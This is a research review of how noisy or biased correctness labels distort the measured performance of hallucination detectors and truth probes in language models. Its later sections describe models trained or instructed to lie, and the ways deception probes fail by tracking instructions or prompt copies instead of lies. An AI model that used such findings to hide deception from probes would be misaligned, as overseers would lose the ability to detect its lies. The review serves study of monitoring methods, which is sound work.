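Santilli and colleagues derive the same four terms. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues derive the case where both shares equal $p$ and the formula becomes $A(1-2p)+p$.

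The shares $a$ and $b$ differ from the false acceptance and false rejection rates because the shares also depend on how many answers are correct. The table shows the effect of flipping a random 10% of labels.

| Truly correct answers | $a$ | $b$ | A true AUROC of 0.80 appears as | A perfect detector appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 5% | 21% | 0.72 | 0.87 |
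| 90% | 1% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.74 |

In the last row, 9% of all answers are correct but labeled wrong, and another 9% are wrong and labeled wrong. Half of the "wrong" labels are therefore mistakes. A detector can look worse on a stronger model because that model makes fewer errors.

Even an accurate judge can make enough labeling errors to lower a detector's measured AUROC substantially. On TruthfulQA, GPT-5-mini accepted 91.5% of correct answers and rejected 99.5% of incorrect ones. At those rates, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.67 if 90% of the answers were correct. Kogilathota and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples. Their model's lowest hallucination rate in any application area was 5.9%. If a random 3% of the labels in that area were wrong, a true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.77.

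Differences between detectors shrink by the same factor, $1-a-b$. In the last row of the table, a true gap of 0.04 appears as about 0.02, and a study would need roughly four times as many answers to detect it. The expected ranking stays the same as long as $a+b$ is below 1. Researchers who know $a$ and $b$ can reverse the formula to recover the true value. Both results require that the detector's scores don't help predict which labels are mistaken, once the true correctness of each answer is known.

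### When length affects both the label and the score

Suppose a model gives 50 correct and 50 wrong answers. In each group, 25 answers are short and 25 are long. All short answers have the same length, and so do all long answers. A string matcher rejects every wrong answer and every long correct one. It accepts 25 answers, all short, and rejects 75, of which 50 are long.

| Detector | AUROC, true labels | AUROC, matcher's labels |
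|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the answer | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| A useful score unrelated to length | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Word count doesn't help find wrong answers, but it predicts the matcher's labels well. When a rejected answer is paired with an accepted one, the rejected answer is longer in two-thirds of the pairs, and the two are the same length in the rest. The useful detector scores lower under these labels, as the formula predicts with $a=0$ and $b=1/3$. Word count therefore ranks above the useful detector, and collecting more answers would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

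Santilli and colleagues call a bias shared by the detector and the label source a mutual bias. They show that whether it raises or lowers the measured AUROC depends on which answers the label source gets wrong. The AUROC is too high if the label source wrongly accepts answers the detector is confident about and wrongly rejects answers the detector is unsure about, and too low if the pattern is reversed.

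Some detectors' scores depend on answer length by construction. Negative sequence probability multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each token and treats a low product as a sign of uncertainty. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.12 for twenty, so the longer answer looks less certain even though its tokens were equally probable. Perplexity averages over the tokens instead, so it is the same for both answers.

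Properties other than length can have the same effect. Santilli and colleagues give the example of rare words, which may raise a detector's uncertainty score and also reduce overlap with the reference answer. This kind of bias would be harder to notice than a length bias.

### Seven label sources on the same answers

Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using eight detectors and seven label sources. Four models with about seven billion parameters answered questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SimpleQA. The label sources included word-overlap scores such as ROUGE-L, two scores based on embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning), the support model AlignScore, and a model judge, Qwen2.5-72B. The detectors included negative sequence probability, perplexity and semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them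 by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups.

Changing only the label source altered the detectors' AUROC values and ranking. Negative sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes changed the most. Two simple baselines, the number of tokens and the number of characters in an answer, did well under most overlap and embedding labels but came last under the model judge's labels. Santilli and colleagues suggest that the same length bias may have inflated the ranking of negative sequence probability in an earlier benchmark, LM-Polygraph.

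As a check on which labels to trust, four annotators labeled each of 450 answers, 150 each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. AlignScore and the model judge agreed best with the annotators. Next was ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which accepts an answer if it contains every word of the reference in the same order. These three label sources also produced more stable rankings of the detectors than the others.

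ROUGE-L recall avoids the length problem because it never divides by the length of the answer. It can't penalize wrong additions, though, so an answer that lists several candidates passes if one of them is right.

The human check gives only limited support for the judge. Annotators were told to compare each answer with the reference, accept extra detail that didn't change the meaning, and not use their own knowledge. The judge was prompted with nearly the same question. Both could therefore accept "Paris, founded in 1887", even though the date is false. Their agreement shows that the judge recognizes the reference answer, but doesn't show that it catches every falsehood. All 450 answers also came from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family as the judge. The evidence that length distorts overlap labels is stronger, because ROUGE-L scores fell with length among answers that all four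 annotators had labeled the same way.

### How far AUROC falls under a judge's labels

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares two label sources in more detail. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. Their prompts asked for the briefest possible answer, with either no examples or five examples of short answers. One set of labels came from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3, and the other from GPT-4o-mini, which compared each answer with the reference.

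The table shows the average AUROC over the three datasets, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with the judge's labels. Length-normalized entropy measures how uncertain the model is about sampled answers, adjusted for their length. EigenScore measures how much the model's internal representations differ between sampled answers. Effective rank and LogDet measure how varied the representations are within one answer.

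| Detector | Llama, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.783 → 0.784 | 0.737 → 0.570 | 0.777 → 0.635 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 → 0.617 | 0.738 → 0.759 | 0.679 → 0.633 | 0.754 → 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.742 → 0.773 | 0.782 → 0.712 | 0.750 → 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.761 → 0.746 | 0.817 → 0.656 | 0.760 → 0.694 |
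| Effective rank | 0.765 → 0.638 | 0.707 → 0.678 | 0.765 → 0.611 | 0.830 → 0.697 |
| LogDet | 0.545 → 0.520 | 0.659 → 0.648 | 0.678 → 0.544 | 0.679 → 0.641 |
| *Answer length* | 0.790 → 0.643 | 0.692 → 0.671 | 0.908 → 0.644 | 0.865 → 0.693 |

For Mistral, all six detectors had a lower AUROC under the judge's labels than under ROUGE-L's. If ROUGE-L's errors were random and the judge made fewer of them, AUROC should have risen, so the drop suggests that the detectors and ROUGE-L share a bias. When the prompt contained no examples, ROUGE-L accepted 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, while the judge accepted 39.0%. Long answers fail ROUGE-L even if they contain the reference, so its labels mostly reflected whether Mistral's answers were short. Length alone predicted those labels with an AUROC of 0.934.

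The largest fall was for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, from 0.852 under ROUGE-L to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, which divides the difference by the lower figure. Dividing by the higher figure gives 31.5%. It may be more informative to say that perplexity lost about three-quarters of its lead over chance, which is 0.5.

The paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" doesn't match its results. On Llama's answers, length-normalized entropy, semantic entropy and perplexity all scored better under the judge's labels than under ROUGE-L, some slightly and some clearly. ROUGE-L therefore overstated the performance of some detectors and understated that of others.

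Adding examples to the prompt reduced the difference between the labels. The average fall across the six detectors shrank from 0.12 to 0.08 for Mistral and from 0.02 to almost zero for Llama. The examples show bare answers such as "Paris", so the model's answers become more like the references and ROUGE-L makes fewer mistakes. The judge agreed with 63% of ROUGE-L's rejections of Mistral's answers without examples and 74% with them. A label source can therefore be adequate for one prompt and poor for another, even with the same model and questions.

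### Raising AUROC by repeating sentences

The researchers also lengthened Mistral's answers by repeating the sentences, without changing the content. With ROUGE-L labels, AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. On SQuAD it rose from 0.842 to 0.948, and on TriviaQA from 0.843 to 0.919.

The ROUGE-L formula may explain this. With a one-word reference and a threshold of 0.3, an answer containing the reference passes if it has at most five words. If the answer's text appears twice, the original can have at most two words, and if it appears five times, only a one-word answer passes. The more an answer is repeated, the shorter the original must be to pass, so a detector related to length predicts the label increasingly well.

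The paper doesn't name the detector in this experiment. The detector's starting AUROCs on NQ-Open and TriviaQA match perplexity's in the main results, but its starting AUROC on SQuAD is 0.842, compared with 0.516 for perplexity.

### Weaknesses in the evidence against ROUGE-L

To justify using the judge, the team had three annotators label each of 200 Mistral answers to NQ-Open questions. ROUGE-L and the judge each flagged 95.7% of the answers that the annotators considered hallucinated. But of all the answers ROUGE-L flagged, the annotators considered only 40% hallucinated, compared with 74% for the judge.

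These percentages don't apply to all answers, because the team selected answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed and didn't weight the results to correct for this. Even so, about a quarter of the judge's rejections in the sample were mistakes, so the AUROC values under its labels are estimates too.

None of the study's 216 AUROC values for individual datasets is below 0.5, although a dozen lie between 0.50 and 0.52. This is puzzling, because a detector that does no better than chance should fall below 0.5 about as often as above it. The study may have reported each detector in whichever direction worked better, treating low scores as the sign of hallucination if high scores did not predict it.

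This would explain why perplexity looked unusually good on Mistral under ROUGE-L labels in the headline result. ROUGE-L rejects long answers, and perplexity was lower for longer answers on Mistral (a correlation of −0.42, compared with 0.84 on Llama), so those labels should have made perplexity look bad. If the direction was reversed, the 0.852 means that perplexity tended to be lower for the answers that ROUGE-L rejected. The fall would still show that the result depends on the labels, but nobody could have used that detector without first learning from labels whether high or low perplexity indicated a hallucination.

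### Why length does well in one study and badly in another

In *The Illusion of Progress*, the length of a single answer has an average AUROC of 0.64 to 0.69 under the judge's labels. The average length of ten sampled answers reaches 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral with examples in the prompt. For Mistral, only semantic entropy scores higher. But in Santilli and colleagues' study, length ranked last under the judge's labels.

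Part of the difference comes from how the studies describe the result. Santilli and colleagues measured the length of one answer, so their result is comparable only with the single-answer figures. When Llama's prompt included examples, single-answer length beat only one of the six detectors, LogDet. Length gave some information about correctness but wasn't a strong detector.

The prompts probably explain much of the remaining difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which makes correct and wrong answers similar in length. The other study asked models to answer "as briefly as possible", so a model that knows the answer can give just a name, while one that doesn't may add explanations or qualifications. Consistent with this, adding five examples of bare answers raised the AUROC of length under the judge's labels from 0.64 to 0.67 for Llama and from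 0.64 to 0.69 for Mistral.

Refusals could also make length a better detector, because the judge's labels count them as hallucinations and they usually take a full sentence. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 22% of the SQuAD questions. But Mistral, also with examples, refused only 11 of the 3,842 TriviaQA questions, and length had its highest AUROC under the judge's labels there, 0.73. Refusals can't be the main reason for that result.

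Differences in data and models are harder to rule out. Both studies used TriviaQA, NQ-Open and the same version of Mistral-7B, but Santilli and colleagues also used SimpleQA, gave the models the relevant passages for SQuAD, and averaged the results over three other models. Running both prompts on the shared model and questions would show how much the prompt matters.

A length baseline is useful in any comparison of detectors. If it does well under accurate labels, wrong answers are longer, and a more complicated detector should have to beat it. But the baseline may also do well because the judge is biased against long answers, for example if its prompt leads it to reject correct elaborations. The baseline's AUROC can't separate these explanations, so people still need to check a sample of long answers.

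### Choosing the label source to suit the detector

If rankings depend on the label source, researchers can make their own detector look better by choosing the labels that favor it, deliberately or not. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this choice could improve a detector's ranking. They tested 14 detectors on answers to questions from CoQA (questions in a conversation about a passage), SQuAD and TriviaQA, and recorded how often each ranked in the top three. As a reference, they used an average over several model judges. Then, for each detector, they picked the label source and settings that favored it most.

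| Detector | Top-three frequency, averaged judges | Top-three frequency, most favorable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the answer built from the likeliest tokens | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| Token probabilities weighted by relevance (TokenSAR) | 0.062 | 0.062 |

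The probability of the least likely token went from rarely ranking in the top three to ranking there half the time. TokenSAR gained nothing, so the right labels don't improve every detector's ranking. The perplexity figure, 0.444, is less certain. It isn't a multiple of one-sixteenth, while all the frequencies under averaged judges are, which suggests that the comparison covered a different set of cases.

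These are upper limits on what selection can achieve, and they don't show that anyone has chosen labels this way. But published studies use many different label sources and thresholds, so a researcher could pick a favorable one and still follow precedent.

Some of the disagreement between overlap scores comes from the software. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that common implementations of ROUGE-2 return zero if either the answer or the reference has fewer than two words, and those of BLEU return zero if either has fewer than four. Most reference answers in these datasets have only one or two words. A correct answer of "Paris" therefore gets a BLEU score of zero and is labelled wrong, even when the reference is "Paris".

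### Averaging over several judges

When a single model judges the answers, the labels can depend on the choice of model and prompt and on random sampling. Ielanskyi and colleagues propose calculating each detector's AUROC with each of several judges' labels and averaging the results. They used versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek as judges, with two prompts. Judging all the answers cost only about $40 because each verdict was just a word or two.

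With a single judge, the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC was as high as 0.04, giving a 95% interval of about ±0.08. Averaging over four judges halved the spread, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit.

Averaging four judges halved the standard deviation because the researchers drew the judges at random from a fixed pool, with replacement. The average of four such draws always has half the standard deviation of a single draw, so the halving doesn't show whether the judges make different mistakes. If every judge in the pool rejects hedged answers, averaging does not remove that bias. The spread of up to 0.04 between single judges is more informative, and it is larger than many published differences between detectors.

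The spread in a detector's AUROC across judges doesn't directly measure uncertainty about how detectors rank. A strict judge may lower the AUROC of two detectors by the same amount, leaving the difference between them unchanged. To compare detectors, researchers should calculate the difference under each judge and see how much it varies.

Averaging AUROC values across judges doesn't correct for label errors that move each value toward 0.5. Suppose half the answers are correct and three judges each mislabel a random 10% of them, independently. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74 against each judge's labels, so the average is also 0.74. If the researchers take the majority label for each answer, only 2.8% of the labels are wrong and the measured AUROC is 0.78. Majority voting is therefore better than averaging at removing independent errors, but reporting a separate AUROC for each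 judge shows how much the result depends on the judge.

Disagreement between judges can also help researchers find bad questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues read the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious faults in most of them. One asked which Canadian-born actor had played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*. The answer is Donald Sutherland, but most of the accepted alternatives were names for a district in Scotland.

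The researchers also used tasks with exact checks, such as code that must pass a set of tests. The detectors ranked differently on these tasks than on trivia questions, and none did best on every task. Exact labels remove the uncertainty about the judge, but they can't show which detector is best for open questions.

### When one model is both judge and part of the detector

Some detectors use a language model to decide whether sampled answers mean the same thing or whether an answer is true. If the same model also supplies the labels, the same mistakes may appear in both the detector's scores and the labels. Santilli and colleagues warn that this could inflate the detector's AUROC. They didn't measure the effect, but expect it to be limited because language-model judges make relatively few errors.

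In the worst case, a detector makes the same mistakes as the judge, which inflates its measured AUROC. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge wrongly accepts five answers and wrongly rejects five. The detector gives its lowest hallucination scores to the five wrongly accepted answers and its highest to the five wrongly rejected ones. If its AUROC on the other 90 answers is 0.90, its measured AUROC on all 100 is 0.92, but its true AUROC is 0.73.

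With one error of each kind instead of five, the figures are 0.90 and 0.86. Errors distort the scores less when they are rare, as Santilli and colleagues argue, but a gain of 0.04 could still put the wrong detector first. Real detectors would share only some of the judge's mistakes, so the effect should usually be smaller.

The judge can also overlap with the model that wrote the answers. Valjakka and colleagues mark the cases in which Llama or Gemma judged its own answers and don't base their main conclusions on those cases. Using a judge from a different developer avoids the most obvious overlap in both situations, although models trained on similar text may still make the same factual errors.

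### Labels in recent detector papers

Word-overlap labels remained in use after these criticisms. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, label an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.5. They argue that this works like keyword grading when references are short. The argument is reasonable for their example answers, which are mostly a few words long, but a four-word answer containing a one-word reference would be labelled incorrect.

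Their detector has the highest AUROC in eight of 12 tests, and its average lead over the next best detector is 0.002 to 0.003 for each of three models. In *The Illusion of Progress*, changing the labels moved averages by as much as 0.17, so a lead this small under a single label source is weak evidence that the detector is better.

Papers from 2026 use both kinds of label. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) accepts an answer if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.7 or if BLEURT, a trained similarity model, gives it more than 0.5. It follows the rule of another detector paper from the same year, except that it averages ROUGE-L over the reference answers instead of taking the highest score. The two versions gave the same label to more than 99% of 148,270 responses, so the result hardly depends on that detail, but both versions could be making the same errors.

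*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) reports that the standard labeling rule for TruthfulQA, which compares the words in an answer with those in the listed options, accepted about half of the wrong answers. The paper attributes this failure to the overlap labels, not to the four detectors, which had AUROC values of 0.69 to 0.89 on TriviaQA.

The effect of random errors of that size on AUROC depends on how often the models are wrong. If half of the wrong answers are labelled correct and no correct answers are labelled wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.70 when half of all answers are actually correct and as 0.64 when 30% are. The detectors could also be less effective on TruthfulQA itself, because models may confidently repeat the misconceptions it tests. Scoring the same answers with better labels would separate the two effects.

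Rankings in that study also varied with the model. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy was the worst of the four detectors for a Llama model with three billion parameters (0.69) and the best for a Qwen model of the same size (0.89). A ranking from one model may therefore not apply to another, even with perfect labels.

Two other recent studies, *DRIFT* (2026) and *CHORD* (2026), have switched to model judges because their researchers consider string matching unreliable. *DRIFT* uses GPT-4o. *CHORD* prompts its judge to separate correct answers, hallucinations and refusals, then reduces these to two labels by grouping refusals with correct answers. *The Illusion of Progress* groups refusals with hallucinations instead. For Llama's SQuAD answers with examples in the prompt, that choice alone would change 22% of the labels.

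## Training and testing probes on correctness labels

Researchers use labels both to train a probe and to test it, so a labeling error can change what the probe detects as well as how good it appears to be.

Suppose a judge mislabels 100 of every 1,000 answers. One probe always matches the truth, and another always matches the judge.

| Probe | Accuracy by the judge's labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
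| Tracks the truth | 90% | 100% |
| Copies the judge | 100% | 90% |

A researcher who tests with the judge's labels will choose the worse probe. Testing on new answers doesn't help if the same judge labels those too.

A probe trained on a judge's labels can learn to copy the judge's errors if they follow a pattern. If the errors are random, the activations don't predict them, and a simple probe with enough examples will learn roughly which answers are correct. But suppose all 100 errors are correct answers that the judge rejected because they were hedged. The activations very likely show whether an answer is hedged, so the probe can learn to reject those answers too.

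The test set therefore needs labels from a different and better source. A second judge that also rejects hedged answers would give the copy 100% again. Labels whose errors are independent of the judge's would rank the two probes correctly, even if they contained more errors. With 20% random errors, for example, the truthful probe would score 80% and the copy 74%. But both scores are far too low, so measuring a probe's accuracy requires better labels than choosing between two probes does.

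### Changing the training labels and the test labels

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, varied the training labels separately from the test labels. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using labels from either AlignScore or a model judge, and tested both against AlignScore labels. The table shows how well each probe ranked the answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

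| Answers | Training labels | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on other datasets | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (SciQ, TriviaQA) | AlignScore | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Short (SciQ, TriviaQA) | Model judge | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Long (PubMedQA) | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Long (PubMedQA) | Model judge | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |

The choice of training labels made little difference for short answers. For long answers, a probe trained on the judge's labels could not predict AlignScore's labels, even on the dataset it was trained on. Probes for long answers looked more robust when they were also tested on the judge's labels.

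Changing only the test labels also affected the conclusions. A probe trained on a different task with AlignScore labels kept 47% of its usual score on short answers when the test labels came from ROUGE-L or exact match, 56% when they came from AlignScore, and 71% when they came from the model judge. The same probe could therefore appear to generalize poorly or fairly well, depending on the test labels.

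It is hard to say which labels to trust for long answers. One of the researchers compared pairs of answers and recorded a preference in 50 pairs per dataset. AlignScore matched 46 of the 50 preferences on TriviaQA but 33 of 50 on XSum, a set of news summaries. The model judge's agreement with the researcher also fell, from 0.94 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge did better than AlignScore on XSum, but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance. The check also didn't cover PubMedQA, where the choice of training labels mattered most.

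### What a "truth" probe may have learned

Even with perfect labels, a probe may have learned something that merely accompanies correctness in the training data. Consider a model that gets the question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?":

| Situation | Correct answer | Model's belief | Model's answer | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the fact, told to be honest | yes | yes | yes | honest |
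| Has a misconception, told to be honest | yes | no | no | honest |
| Knows the fact, told to lie | yes | yes | no | lie |
| Knows the fact, told to lie but doesn't | yes | yes | yes | lie |

If all the training examples resemble the top row, a probe could learn to predict any of the first three columns and get the same training score. Researchers can tell which one it learned only from cases where the columns differ. The model's belief is the hardest to test because nobody can observe it directly, so researchers usually substitute the model's own verdict on its answer.

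### When correctness and the model's own verdict disagree

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested whether probes follow external correctness or the model's own judgement of its answer. Four models (Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B) answered math problems and questions about which actor played a film role, eight times per question. Lu kept the questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer and randomly picked one of each per question.

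Lu then asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct, and kept a pair only if the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 70% or at most 30% for both answers. The activations came from the last token of the answer, before the request for a verdict.

This produces four groups, shown here with the counts for Qwen2.5-7B on math:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
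|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A: 2,139 | B: 168 |
| Wrong answer | C: 1,719 | D: 588 |

Correctness and the model's verdict conflict in groups B and C. A probe that tracks correctness should score the rejected correct answers in B above the endorsed wrong answers in C, and a probe that tracks the model's verdict should do the opposite.

Each probe is a direction in activation space, and an answer's score is the projection of its activation onto that direction. The plain correctness direction is the average activation of correct answers minus that of wrong ones. Fitting it doesn't require the model's verdicts on its answers, but the direction can still reflect them. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 93% of its correct math answers and 75% of its wrong ones, so the two averages differ in endorsement as well as in correctness.

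Lu also fitted two directions that give the four groups equal weight. With $\mu_A$ as the average activation in group A, and so on, they are

$$W_{\text{verdict}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_C-\mu_D)\bigr]$$

$$W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(\mu_A-\mu_C)+(\mu_B-\mu_D)\bigr]$$

$W_{\text{verdict}}$ compares endorsed and rejected answers of the same correctness, and $W_{\text{correct}}$ compares correct and wrong answers that got the same verdict. Their sum is $\mu_A-\mu_D$, the contrast between endorsed correct answers and rejected wrong ones.

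Lu fitted each direction on one subject and tested it on the conflict cases of the other. The table shows the probability that an endorsed wrong answer scored above a rejected correct one, averaged over the middle and later layers. This probability would be below 0.5 for a direction that followed correctness.

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Plain correctness | $W_{\text{verdict}}$ | $W_{\text{correct}}$ |
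|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | math → films | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films → math | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | math → films | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | films → math | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | math → films | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | films → math | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3-7B | math → films | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-3-7B | films → math | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

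Every value is above 0.5, although the last one in the $W_{\text{correct}}$ column could be due to chance. The plain direction, fitted only on correctness labels, favored endorsed wrong answers in all eight transfers.

$W_{\text{correct}}$ also fails, which is surprising because it should cancel out the verdicts. Lu's regression on all four groups suggests why. With the question and the verdict held fixed, correct answers scored higher along $W_{\text{correct}}$, with standardized coefficients of 0.10 to 0.23, but the coefficients for endorsement were larger, at 0.35 to 0.69. The direction carries some information about correctness, but the verdict outweighs it in the conflict cases.

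Testing $W_{\text{correct}}$ on new questions from the same subject didn't generally solve the problem. In the conflict cases, it tended to rank correct answers above wrong ones only for Llama's math answers (AUROC 0.69). Its AUROC was between 0.22 and 0.48 for the other seven combinations of model and subject.

The pattern also held on the multiple-choice test MMLU and on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, even though neither dataset was used for fitting. In all 16 tests, $W_{\text{verdict}}$ ranked endorsed answers above rejected ones and $W_{\text{correct}}$ ranked wrong answers above correct ones, though five of the $W_{\text{correct}}$ results could be chance. In the main tests, adjusting for answer length and the probability the model assigned to its answer didn't remove the difference between the directions.

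Lu's sample is highly selective. OLMo produced only 362 usable pairs from 5,549 math problems, so the results don't show how often a probe would go wrong on ordinary answers. The largest model tested has 14 billion parameters. All the probes are differences between averages, so a nonlinear probe might better separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Lu also notes that a "yes" may reflect commitment to an answer or familiarity with it, rather than anything like belief.

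Label errors could exaggerate the effect. Lu's film data contains 159 questions for which different records list different actors, and an answer is marked wrong unless it names the actor in its own record, even if it names someone else who played the role. If the model endorses such an answer, the answer goes into group C, and a probe that correctly scores it highly seems to follow the model's verdict. These questions supplied only 1.4% to 2.4% of the film answers, but other roles may have unlisted actors too. Label error is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the probes showed the same pattern on the math answers, which are single numbers that a program can check reliably.

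### Labels that coincide with the model's output

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the model should give the correct answer in some conversations and the opposite answer in others. A system prompt tells the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report the value truthfully if the user is an "ally" and report the opposite if the user is a "rival". The model replies with one of two letters whose meanings change each time, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting the letter.

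A probe fitted only on ally conversations gets identical labels whether the researcher means "the true value" or "the answer the model should give". In rival conversations the two labels are opposites, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true value}} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1$$

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it lied in every rival conversation. A probe fitted on final-layer activations from ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in rival conversations. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the true value was still there. Judging by the first probe alone, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labeled lies, so separating the labels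 may not account for the whole improvement.

Ordinary validation can't reveal the ambiguity. Jayabahu compared two probes on a version of the game in which a prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to lie to rivals. One probe was fitted on conversations with that same prompt, and the other on conversations with a differently worded prompt. Both identified the value in every held-out ally conversation. On the same set of rival conversations, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second had an AUROC of 0.986.

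The prompt states the secret value, so the successful probe may only be detecting a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two numbers. For Gemma-2-9B, a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which makes copying a less likely explanation. But no model in the harder version lied reliably. Jayabahu mentions other studies in which deception probes scored below chance but doesn't claim that coinciding labels caused those failures.

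### Lie detectors labeled by instruction

Researchers who want to detect lies often run a model with an honest instruction and a deceptive one, then train a probe to tell the two apart. The label says which instruction the model received, and the model may not have followed it. Jayabahu calculates how often this label matches actual lying when both instructions are equally common and the deceptive one asks for a lie:

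$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\bigr]$$

Here $d$ is the share of answers that are lies under each instruction. Measured in the game, the values vary widely:

| Model and deceptive instruction | Lies when told to be honest | Lies when told to lie | Instruction matches behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, standard | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B, softened | 0% | 89% | 94.5% |
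| Llama-3.1-8B, standard | 11.8% | 68.8% | 78.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, hint only | 0% | 3.8% | 51.9% |

If the instruction to lie or tell the truth matches what the model does in 100% of cases, the data can't show whether a probe detects lies or instructions. If they match in 78.5% of cases, a probe that perfectly identifies the instruction will be right about lying 78.5% of the time without detecting lies at all.

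To tell whether a probe detects the instruction or the behavior, researchers need answers that contradict the instruction, such as truthful answers from a model told to lie. Obedient models rarely give such answers. If the instruction and behavior match in 95% of cases, it takes about 500 trials to get 25 mismatches. Jayabahu tried five wordings of the instructions, but only two produced enough obedient and disobedient answers for a test. With those two wordings, probes trained to recognize the deceptive instruction separated lies from truthful answers with AUROCs of 0.607 and 0.080.

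Some studies insert a ready-made response instead of letting the model answer. Jayabahu reports that Natarajan and colleagues (2026) pair the same factual statement with both instructions, so the label does not indicate whether the statement is false. In Jayabahu's own version, the inserted responses mentioned no value and so contained no lies. Probes still identified the instruction with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new conversations and wordings.

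Labeling by instruction can still produce a useful detector. Jayabahu reports that probes Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained this way reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception they hadn't seen in training. The researchers noted that their probe responded partly to whether a scenario involved deception at all. Such a detector might catch many lies but also flag an honest answer in a conversation about lying.

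### Statements a model knows nothing about

True/false labels cause a different problem if a probe is supposed to show what a model knows. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for treating it as true or false. The label reflects human knowledge, but training still forces the probe to find a matching difference in the model.

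Suppose a model encodes the correct label for 60% of a balanced set of true and false statements and has no information about the rest. A probe that read this information perfectly would classify those statements and half of the others correctly, for an accuracy of 80%. A researcher would probably blame the missing 20 points on the probe and might switch to one that scored a few points higher by using an unrelated pattern in the statements.

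Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose three labels. Let $K$ be what the model has learned, $\phi$ a statement, and $\zeta$ and $\xi$ thresholds for sufficient support:

- True: $P(\phi \mid K) \ge \zeta$
- False: $P(\neg\phi \mid K) \ge \xi$
- Neither: both probabilities fall short of their thresholds

They can't compute these probabilities, so they approximate the third class with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Their probe, sAwMIL, examines every token of a statement and combines three classifiers, one for each label. It then uses conformal prediction to return a set of possible labels, with more than one label indicating uncertainty. This statistical method guarantees that the set contains the dataset's label at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

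The tests covered 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters and used statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, some of them invented. Standard true/false probes often confidently labeled the invented statements true or false, even though conformal prediction allowed them to abstain. The sAwMIL probe did better, including on subjects it hadn't been trained on. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, although a probe with a single true/false scale assumes they are.

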